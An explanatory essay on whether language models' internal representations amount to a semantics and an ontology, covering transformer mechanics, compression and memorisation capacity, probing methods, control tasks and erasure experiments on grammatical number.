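# Whether a language model's internal representations amount to a semantics and an ontology

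## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set in training by running the program over enormous amounts of human writing and correcting its predictions. Nobody programs in a dictionary or a list of the things that exist. Yet the trained program completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", so it must contain something related to Poland, capitals and Warsaw.

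A popular version of the claim is that training leaves patterns of the world in the weights, and that these patterns are the model's own meanings and ontology, roughly its inventory of the kinds of things that exist and how they relate. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a conversation recorded in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) that a network that learns to predict text learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", and called the text a projection of the world. *ChatGPT Exploring the Digital Wilderness*, a working paper presented on the forum LessWrong, refers to an "implicit ontological structure encoded in LLMs' weights". In *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method*, Rothenfusser and Blando (2025) start from the premise that models have intricate internal representations of the world and try to turn them into a geometry that people can read.

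These claims are not all the same. The LessWrong paper argues that models lack genuine referential meaning because they have no sensorimotor experience, but that they still have an ontology. Sutskever's phrase suggests that a model's representations are tied to the world itself. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, and knowing what a model does with a sentence helps show why the difference matters.

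### One prompt from start to finish

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose that "The capital of Poland is" makes five tokens, one per word. The program looks each token up in a table and replaces it with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) examines Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, layer by layer. Each vector in that model has 2,560 numbers, so each token becomes a point in a 2,560-dimensional space. At this stage, "Poland" gets the same vector whatever the rest of the text is about.

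The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 34 of them in this model. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information between tokens: for each token, a head computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and brings over a mixture of information from them, weighted by relevance. A feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector and leave the old value in the sum. If h is a token's vector as it enters a layer with k heads, the vector that leaves is

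h′ = h + (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) + m

where each a is the contribution of one head and m is the contribution of the feed-forward network. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Since attention in these models only looks backwards, the vector over "Poland" can pick up information from "The capital of" but none from "is". Whatever the model needs for its answer has to reach the vector over the last token, because the prediction comes from there.

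At the top of the stack the program compares that last vector with one stored vector u for every token w in the vocabulary. The comparison gives a score, s(w) = u(w) · h, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(w) = exp s(w) / Σ exp s(v), with the sum running over all tokens v.

If the model works as intended, "Warsaw" ranks highest. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

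Researchers have traced some of the steps by which models recall facts. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) ran 225 prompts like "As we all know, the capital of X is" through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. They applied the final readout to the last token's vector after every layer. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9 (counting from zero), and the capital's name overtook it at layer 10. Two attention heads had carried the country's name to the last position, and a feed-forward network then added a vector that pushed the sum towards the capital. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found similar additive updates in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters.

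A similar handover occurs in Gemma. Zahedi and colleagues took a prompt about Russia and overwrote the vector at the "Russia" token with the corresponding vector from a prompt about Japan. This changed the answer from Moscow to Tokyo when done at layers up to 21, but had no effect from layer 22 on, because later tokens already held the information needed for the answer.

### What training fixes and what each prompt brings

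Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a corpus that often contains trillions of words and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. An optimization algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) calls the resulting base model "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine" because it continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chatbot by training it on example prompts with good responses, then on responses that people have ranked. They also train the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

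Some of the views below depend partly on how much post-training changes the model internally. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) argues that post-training mostly controls the output and leaves the internal representations largely unchanged, citing earlier GPT models that showed similar semantic abilities without it. This evidence is more about behaviour than internal states, and it comes from models that predate the reasoning stage of training. Schüle notes that the philosophers Mollo and Millière take the contrary view.

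The weights are fixed once training ends, so the same weights process every input. Activations are the numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular input. For a five-token prompt, Gemma-3-4B-it produces 5 × 34 vectors of 2,560 numbers, or 435,200 numbers, counting only the output vectors of each layer. Schüle gives the example of the word "play", which has one vector in "the children play" and a different one in "theatrical play". The weights supply a single starting vector for the word, and the layers change it depending on the context. A layer's activation space is the set of all positions its vectors could take.

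The popular claim is about weights, while most of the experiments cited for it measure activations. The two are compatible if we think of the weights as a disposition to produce certain activations from certain inputs. Sometimes the weights can also be examined directly. Lv and colleagues took the weight matrix that one of their two heads uses to transform its input, applied it to the starting vector of a country's name, and found some capital cities among the highest-scoring words. GPT-2's weights therefore contain something that links countries to capitals, even when the model isn't processing a prompt.

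### Features, probes and what they find

Five terms recur in this research. A *feature* is a property that a model's activations are said to mark, usually as a direction in activation space. For example, "is the name of a country" would be a feature if the vectors for "Poland" and "France" lay further along some direction than the vectors for "soup" and "Tuesday". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists three things that researchers call features: directions, the elements of a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and the nodes of a circuit, which is a part of the network that produces some behaviour.

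A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a property from the activations. For instance, a probe might learn to tell from the vectors at one layer whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, with probes for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

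An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations or weights to see how the output changes. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and replaced the "Texas" component of the vector over "Dallas" at layer 21 with one for "California". The answer changed from Austin, at 92%, to Sacramento, at 89%. "Texas" was also readable in the vector over the last token, but the same kind of swap there almost never produced the new state's capital. Being able to read something from a vector therefore does not show that the model uses it.

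The terms *vehicle* and *content* come from philosophy. A *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as the pattern of activations over the subject of a sentence. *Content* is what the vehicle is about, and it determines when the vehicle is correct. For example, if a pattern has the content that the subject is plural, it is wrong when it appears over a singular subject. Researchers can use probes and interventions to identify candidate vehicles, but philosophers dispute whether any of these candidates has content and, if so, what gives it that content.

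### Four senses of "semantics"

Saying that a model "has a semantics" may mean only that a formal theory assigns truth conditions to its states. A logician could let one activation pattern stand for Poland, another for Warsaw and a third for the relation between a country and its capital, and stipulate that the combination is true exactly when Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The states then have truth conditions because the logician assigned them. A second logician could assign different ones to the same activation patterns, and a model does not come with an assignment of its own. Søgaard (2025) makes this point in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* when setting out the sceptics' case, saying that neither the coefficients nor the layers come with a function that translates them into meanings.

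According to inferential semantics, an expression or state gets its meaning from its relations to other expressions or states. Søgaard's example is that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Logical words are the clearest case, since many philosophers hold that "and" gets its meaning from the rules for inferring sentences that contain it and for drawing conclusions from them. A model's state for Poland would have meaning in this sense through its links to the states for Warsaw, Europe and countries in general, whether or not any of these states was connected to anything outside the model.

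Referential semantics requires a model's internal state to be about something in the world, such as Poland, the actual country. Søgaard further divides this sense into strong reference, to the world itself, and weak reference, to some representation of the world, such as the vectors of an image-processing system. Weak reference is easier to test, but it leaves open how those other representations come to be about anything.

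Finally, people may mean that the model's outputs have meaning. The word "Warsaw" on a road sign refers to a city although nothing inside the sign does, and the same word on a chatbot's screen might also get its reference from how people use it. Meaningful outputs therefore do not show that the model's internal states have content. Some theories do connect the two questions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes one of them, semantic internalism, on which an expression gets its meaning from the concept that an individual associates with it. An internalist who asks whether the words on the screen have meaning must therefore also ask what is inside the machine.

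### Who grants which kind of meaning

Søgaard sorts the literature by four yes-or-no questions: whether a view grants models (1) inferential semantics, (2) reference through their internal structure, (3) reference through outside causes, such as the training text and the people who wrote it, and (4) reference through outside causes only if they are chatbots. The answers can combine in 16 ways, or 12 if the last two can't both be yes. Søgaard finds defenders for five of these combinations and adds a sixth.

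| Position | Inferential semantics | Reference through internal structure | Reference through outside causes | Reference through outside causes, chatbots only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | no | no | no | no |
| P2 | yes | no | no | no |
| P3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| P4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| P5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| P6 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Søgaard attributes P1, the view that models are all syntax, to the philosopher John Searle, whose argument dates from 1980, to the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, and to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. William Rapaport, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, and Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy hold P2. Ellie Pavlick and Holger Lyre defend P3, as Søgaard did in earlier papers. On P4, reference depends on belonging to the right chain of speakers and writers. Its holders are mostly philosophers of language: Herman Cappelen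 and Josh Dever, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, and Steffen Koch. P5 is the position of Patrick Butlin and of Mollo and Millière, for whom training on human feedback makes the difference. P6 is the combination that Søgaard now defends.

A "yes" in the table does not always concern the inside of a model. Søgaard distinguishes producing meaningful words, having internal states with content, and understanding words, but assumes nothing about internal states, so some of the P4 entries are theories of output. Lederman and Mahowald, for instance, argue that a model's text derives its meaning from the human text behind it, and Søgaard concedes that they are arguably agnostic about whether the model understands anything.

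### Three senses of "ontology"

In philosophy, the ontological commitment of a theory is what must exist for the theory to be true. Anyone who asserts that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, is committed to the existence of Poland. In computer science, an engineering ontology is an explicit specification of the categories and relations used to describe a domain. *KROMA* (2025), a system that matches such specifications to one another, defines an ontology as a finite set of concept names and a set of relations between them. A working ontology consists of the kinds, individuals and relations that a system distinguishes and uses in its processing, whether or not anyone has written them down.

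The popular claim is about a working ontology. This is easy to confuse with the engineering sense, because a researcher has to write down a list of categories to report what a model distinguishes. That list may depend as much on the researcher as on the model. Rothenfusser and Blando's "vector ontology", a space whose dimensions are meaningful categories for a chosen domain, is near the boundary between the two senses.

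Søgaard ties ontology directly to meaning: "You need an ontology to make non-trivial inferences." To infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, a system needs, in some form, the information that cars are vehicles. If that is right, everyone who holds P2 or a later position must grant that the model has a working ontology of some kind, even if they deny that its states refer to anything. *ChatGPT Exploring the Digital Wilderness* accepts that combination, an ontology made of relations among concepts but not anchored in the things those concepts are about.

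## What "compression" means when said of a language model

People who credit language models with an ontology often argue from compression. They reason that because the training text is vastly bigger than the model, the model must have reduced it to knowledge of what the text is about. This argument combines three claims. The first is that a program that predicts text can also compress it, which is a theorem. The second is that a model's weights are a lossy summary of its training text, which researchers can check by measurement. The third is that compressing so much text into so little space forces the model to represent the world, which is much harder to establish.

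### A predictor is a compressor

Compression works by giving short codes to likely things and long codes to unlikely ones. If a model assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, the ideal code for that token is −log₂ p bits long. The code length of a whole text is the sum over its tokens:

L(x₁ … xₙ) = −Σ log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, encoding the text takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A program that assigned equal probability to every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary would need log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits per token, or about 47 bits in total.

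Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to encode the text as a file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. In the example, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64. The encoder then writes a binary number that identifies the final interval, which takes about six digits. The decoder runs the same model, recovers the first token by finding which part of the interval contains the number, feeds that token to the model and repeats. A model that predicts the text poorly produces a longer file, but the decoder still recovers the text exactly.

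The average code length is the cross-entropy loss that pretraining minimises. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that a model with a lower loss on some text can therefore store that text in fewer bits. The link between prediction and compression goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, and Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, showed that a compressor can also be used to predict. They turned gzip, an ordinary file compressor, into a text and image generator by making a continuation more probable the fewer bits it added to the file. The theorem therefore also applies to gzip, which few people would say has an ontology.

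The same researchers tested how well Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, compresses data. It reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. Wikipedia was part of Chinchilla's training data, which may have helped. But the model also reduced image patches to 48.0%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the model. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text and its weights didn't change during the test, so it must have adapted to the images and sounds through its activations.

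These figures leave out the model itself, which is also needed to decompress the file. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues included this, the "compressed" gigabyte came to 14,008% of its original size. A model that large saves space overall only on a very large amount of data. For a transformer with only 3.2 million weights, which they had trained on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file, including the model raised the figure from 17.0% to 17.7%.

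### The weights are a lossy summary of the corpus

A two-part code counts both the model and the data. If L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe a model M, and L(D | M) is the code length of the data D under that model, the total is

L(M) + L(D | M)

The minimum description length principle favors the model that minimizes the combined length of the model's description and the data encoded with it. This total is very small for a million alternating zeros and ones, because a one-line program generates them. A million fair coin tosses are hard to describe more briefly than by listing the results. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) relates this principle to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. No algorithm can compute that length in general, but any working compressor gives an upper bound.

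When a language model is used to compress its full training corpus, its weights add little to the total length. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights and a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, describing that model takes less than 0.01 bits per token. A prequential code avoids sending the weights at all. The sender and the receiver start from the same untrained network, and both train it on each stretch of text after that text has arrived. The total length is then the training script plus the code lengths for each stretch, but both sides have to do all the training.

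Both codes are lossless because they include the corrections to the model's predictions. Developers keep only the weights, so the question is how much of the corpus the weights hold without the corrections.

Morris and colleagues measured this with strings of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so a model could encode the strings in fewer bits only by memorizing them, at least in part. They trained small models like GPT-2, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on larger and larger sets of strings, and computed the code length that each trained model gave to its set. The total saving levelled off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. For example, a model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 whole strings. Doubling the precision of the weights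 from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information language models can store. They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together with the person's gender make up 47.6 bits. They wrote these facts into English biographies, trained models on them, and used the models' losses on the names and facts to calculate how many bits the weights must contain. The models reached about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

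Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and got only 0.78 bits per weight. The number of bits per weight evidently depends on what the model memorises and how researchers train it.

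Some stored bits may also be useful only for recitation. Allen-Zhu and Li report that when every biography has one fixed wording, a model can learn it word for word but use almost none of its facts to answer questions. Varying the wording fixes this. We therefore can't tell from a capacity figure whether a model has a fact in a form that the rest of its processing can use.

Whichever figure is right, a model's capacity is far smaller than its training corpus. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights would hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens it trained on. Chinchilla's result on Wikipedia works out to roughly 0.66 bits per character, or 2.7 bits for a four-character token. Even with prediction that good, the 15 trillion tokens would take up about 40 trillion bits, 1,400 times the model's capacity. The estimate of 3.6 comes from models hundreds of times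 smaller and may not carry over exactly, but even if all 16 bits of every weight stored text, the model's capacity would still be too small by a factor of about 300.

### From limited memory to a model of the world

The argument that compression produces a world model goes roughly like this:

1. Training rewards a model for giving its corpus a shorter code.
2. The model is too small to memorise the corpus, so most of the saving has to come from regularities that many texts share.
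3. Texts share these regularities because they describe the same world.
4. A model that compresses text well therefore contains a model of the world.

According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, Sutskever and others hold a broader version of this view, that effective compression can give rise to intelligence.

Good evidence suggests that models rely more on shared regularities when their training data exceeds their capacity. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on real web text with duplicates removed. With small training sets, the models memorised individual passages. Once the set exceeded a model's capacity, it memorised less of particular passages and performed better on new text. The researchers also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage to see whether the models would produce the rest. With enough training data, the models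 completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so memory of a particular passage no longer made a difference. One theory the researchers offer is that a full model has to share information between passages to save capacity.

A model that runs out of room can forget facts instead of generalising. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text at a ratio of one to seven, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each fact still appeared 100 times. A shortage of room is also not always necessary for generalisation, since networks sometimes generalise long after they have memorised their training data, which researchers call grokking. The training loss corresponds only to L(D | M) and leaves out L(M), so training doesn't directly search for the shortest or neatest description. The number of weights limits how much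 a model can store, but the model can use that capacity inefficiently.

The inference from text to world is more doubtful. A good compressor of English has to predict that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, and that someone who starts to repeat a popular myth will finish it in the usual way. Treating the myth as false improves compression only if writers treat it as false too. Sutskever's phrase "the process that produced the text" is accurate because that process includes the writers, with their errors and conventions, as well as the things they write about.

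Some structure that looks like knowledge of the world can come from word statistics alone. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry of categories and subcategories to how often words appear together. It builds on theoretical work about static embeddings, the fixed vectors that older programs such as word2vec assign to words. If a continuous attribute such as latitude or season affects which words occur together, the embeddings form smooth shapes such as maps and circles. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) considers whether word statistics could also explain experiments that use probes to read places, dates or feelings from a model's activations. Neighbouring cities tend to appear in similar texts, so a probe might recover their positions from word associations even if the model contains no map. To test this,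 the paper reruns four published analyses with static embeddings in place of the activations.

A defender can reply that neighbouring cities appear in similar texts *because* they are neighbours. That seems right, so the word statistics do carry information about geography. But we can't tell from this whether a model's states are about the cities or about the words, because either kind of state could shorten the code by the same amount.

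A compressed description of the world may not contain separable concepts. Hu proposes a measure for this problem called excess information, which is the number of extra bits needed to describe a body of experience as several separate parts instead of as one whole. A good set of concepts has little excess information, but a description that never divides experience has none, so a preference for short codes isn't enough to produce separate concepts of birds, shovels and yellow things. Networks can also represent several features in the same dimensions, which saves space but makes the features harder to separate.

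Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked for separable parts with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They fed a model sentences like "This is a shovel" and then added one to five adjectives. If the entries stood for separate concepts, "yellow shovel" should keep the entries for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Instead, the active entries changed in ways that differed substantially from what people would regard as a change of concept. The dictionary may partly explain this mismatch, but sufficiently large dictionaries passed a similar test on artificial activations that the researchers had built from known features.

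### Comparing models' categories with people's

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, asked whether models and people strike the same balance between compression and meaning. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a much more typical bird than a penguin. The team took the vectors for these items from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion weights and grouped nearby vectors together using the k-means algorithm.

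The groups matched human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.45 with their input vectors and about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older 340-million-weight model trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60. Word2vec and a similar program, GloVe, scored about as high as the best modern language models, which suggests that recovering broad categories doesn't require much more than word statistics.

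The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the vector for an item, such as "robin", was to the vector for its category, such as "bird", and compared the rankings with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text. Bolik and colleagues also found little agreement when they repeated the test, and their dictionary entries did no better than the raw vectors. Both studies measured only the closeness of two vectors, and a model could contain information about typicality in some other form.

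To score the balance itself, Shani and colleagues added up two costs:

cost = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For example, if we divide eight items into two groups of four, learning an item's group narrows it from eight candidates to four, so the complexity is 1 bit. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and β sets how much distortion counts. With β = 1, the sum of complexity and distortion was lower for the models' groups than for the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, whereas people keep "inefficient" categories that retain more nuance and help them reason flexibly.

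This comparison favours the models because k-means works by reducing the distortion term, and human categories were not designed to do that. The result therefore shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters of vectors, which is a weaker claim than that people compress less efficiently.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, take nearly the opposite view of people, citing converging evidence that human systems of categories are close to optimal compressors. They test models on colour names, where the human data are unusually rich. Models that repeatedly learned and passed on made-up colour vocabularies reorganised random systems into more efficient ones, as people do. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of solutions found among humans, while other leading models settled on simple ones. Imel and Zaslavsky probably disagree with Shani and colleagues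 because the two teams count different things as meaning. In the colour research, a good category has to convey something outside the system, namely which colour the speaker has in mind. Shani and colleagues had no such outside variable for birds and furniture, as they acknowledge, so they used closeness between vectors.

Whether compression seems to matter for ability also depends on how it is measured. Shani and colleagues found no link between their compression measure and scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, although the correlations (−0.20 linear, 0.51 rank) leave the question fairly open. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) did find a link, using the estimated information a model's activations carry about the text that follows, divided by the information they carry about the text so far. A ratio of 1 means that the activations keep only what helps with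 prediction. Across six families of models, a higher ratio went with better results on six benchmarks. The two findings are compatible because Shani and colleagues measured how tightly nouns cluster, while Conklin and colleagues measured how well a model discards information that doesn't help it predict text.

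## What it takes for a model to encode something

When people say that a language model "encodes" some property X, they may mean any of four things:

1. X left a causal trace in the weights during training.
2. A probe can decode X from the model's activations.
3. The model uses the information that the probe decodes.
4. The state that carries the information can be wrong about X.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it. Only the last attributes content to a state, because content determines when a state is correct or wrong.

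The claim about traces is almost always true. Nearly everything that affected the corpus, including typing errors, also affected the weights. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that labelled photographs of horses correctly. Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifier relied on a watermark that happened to appear on all the horse pictures in its data. Horses had left a trace in the network's weights, because the pictures would not have existed without horses, but the network was detecting the watermark.

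### Why decoding is cheap

If a probe can tell from a model's activations whether a subject is singular or plural, this looks like a discovery about the model. However, the information was already in the sentence. Let S be a sentence, R the activations that the model computes from it, and T some property of the sentence. The mutual information I(T; R) is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces our uncertainty about T. Since the model computes R from S alone,

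I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

A model's activations can't carry more information about a property of a sentence than the sentence itself does. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that the two carry equal information if no two sentences produce the same activations. A powerful enough program could then work out from the activations anything that a program could work out from the sentence, including whether the sentence has an even number of vowels, which nobody would expect a model to represent.

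The assumption that different sentences produce different activations is plausible. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers contain operations that can't be reversed for arbitrary vectors, but concludes that language models are invertible on the inputs they receive. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) states the same conclusion in its title.

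Pimentel and colleagues also estimated how much information BERT's activations add to the word alone. For parts of speech, BERT did better than a word-only control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it did better in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%.

Decoding is also easy because the probe itself can learn the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's success might come from this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from before the spread of transformers. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always get tag 17, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising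 which word goes with which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this type scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

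Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that we should prefer weaker probes. They argue that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain, and that learning the task is no different from finding the information. This seems correct, but Hewitt and Liang were asking a different question. If we want to know what a model could do with its activations, a probe should be no better at decoding than the model's own later layers, and how easily those layers can extract the information matters more than how much there is.

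Researchers still use control tasks, now designed around the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activation vectors from a chain of reasoning would help a model succeed when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the chain help more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the margin averaged 0.284 for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 0.263 for a Qwen model with 7 billion.

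### What truth probes pick up

A selective probe may still detect a different property from the one its designers intended. A probe trained on true statements like "Paris is the capital of France" and false ones like "Rome is the capital of France" might learn to detect truth, or it might learn to detect whether the subject and the rest of the sentence usually appear together in text. Either property would work equally well on these examples.

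Negated statements test whether a probe detects truth or only which words go together. "Paris is not the capital of France" is false, even though its words go together. Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Probes that could distinguish true from false among ordinary statements failed to generalise to negated ones, so they weren't detecting truth in general.

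The activations may still contain something more general. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reported two relevant directions in activation space. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, while the other separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two and makes errors on negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate the direction that works for both. The failure on negated sentences was therefore partly due to the training data, but even the more general direction may correspond to something narrower than truth that nobody has yet separated from it.

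### The information and use conditions

According to Millière and Buckner, naturalistic theories of representation have converged on two main conditions. The *information condition* requires a state to reliably carry information about what it represents. The *use condition* requires this information to guide the system's later processing and behaviour, so that altering the state changes the behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the state is supposed to represent.

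Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns these conditions into experiments. A pattern of activations meets the information condition if a probe can read the property from it on examples the probe wasn't trained on. To test for use, researchers remove only the information about the property from the activations and check whether the output gets worse *in an expected way*.

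That last phrase rules out interventions that change the output without removing the information they target. Suppose a model is continuing "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we erase the information that the subject is singular, the model should no longer favor either verb, perhaps giving each 50%. If it instead switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention would have changed the verb's tense but left the model's preference for a singular verb intact.

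Harding's test is difficult to carry out perfectly. We don't know how the later layers extract a property, so we have to remove the information for every probe that could plausibly stand in for them. Otherwise, the later layers might still extract it in a way we missed. The same vector also carries information about many other properties, so an intervention meant to remove grammatical number might also scramble information about which word is the subject. Researchers can train probes for the other properties to check that their outputs stay roughly the same, and can compare the intervention with random changes of similar size. Harding accepts that actual experiments only approximate the ideal and that the evidence for a representation therefore comes in degrees.

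### Singular or plural: a worked example

Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with subject–verb agreement. Researchers decode from the model's internal representations whether the subject is singular or plural, erase that information, and correct it where it is wrong.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues carried out the first two steps on a 12-layer version of BERT. They gave the model sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" with the main verb hidden, and checked whether it gave more probability to "goes" or "go". The plural "keys" makes this harder, since a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "go".

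Their probe was linear. If r is the vector of 768 numbers over a word, the probe's estimate is

P(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

where training sets the vector θ and the number b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the vectors over nouns, these probes removed nearly all uncertainty about number at every layer. At the position of the hidden verb there was nothing to read at first, but the information built up over roughly the first seven layers. BERT therefore passed the information condition.

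To erase what a probe had found, the researchers removed the part of each vector that lies along θ:

r′ = r − ((θ · r) / (θ · θ)) θ

For example, if θ is (1, 0) and r is (3, 4), then r′ is (0, 4). Every vector is now zero along θ, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them. Other directions may still carry information about number, so the researchers trained a new probe on the altered vectors, erased its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property.

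Erasing number information at the subject's position made BERT worse at choosing the verb, but only at layer 8 or earlier. At the verb's position, erasing it hurt performance only in the last few layers. The information had evidently moved from the subject to the verb, much as a country's name moves to the last token in the models that recall capitals. Most of it passed through other words. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, while blocking it from every word to the subject lowered accuracy by up to 40.

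The effect depended on which directions were erased. Erasing the directions that the probes had learned from verbs did no harm at the subject, and erasing those learned from nouns did no harm at the verb. This makes it less likely that erasure just damages the vectors. A probe's accuracy can also be misleading. One probe trained on nouns and verbs together identified grammatical number almost perfectly, yet erasing its directions at the hidden verb had little effect on BERT's choice.

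The last step is to look at sentences that the model gets wrong. Suppose that the subject is singular and the model produces a plural verb. If the probe decodes "plural" from the activations, and pushing them towards "singular" makes the model produce the singular verb, that is some evidence that the model encoded the subject as plural and that this caused the mistake.

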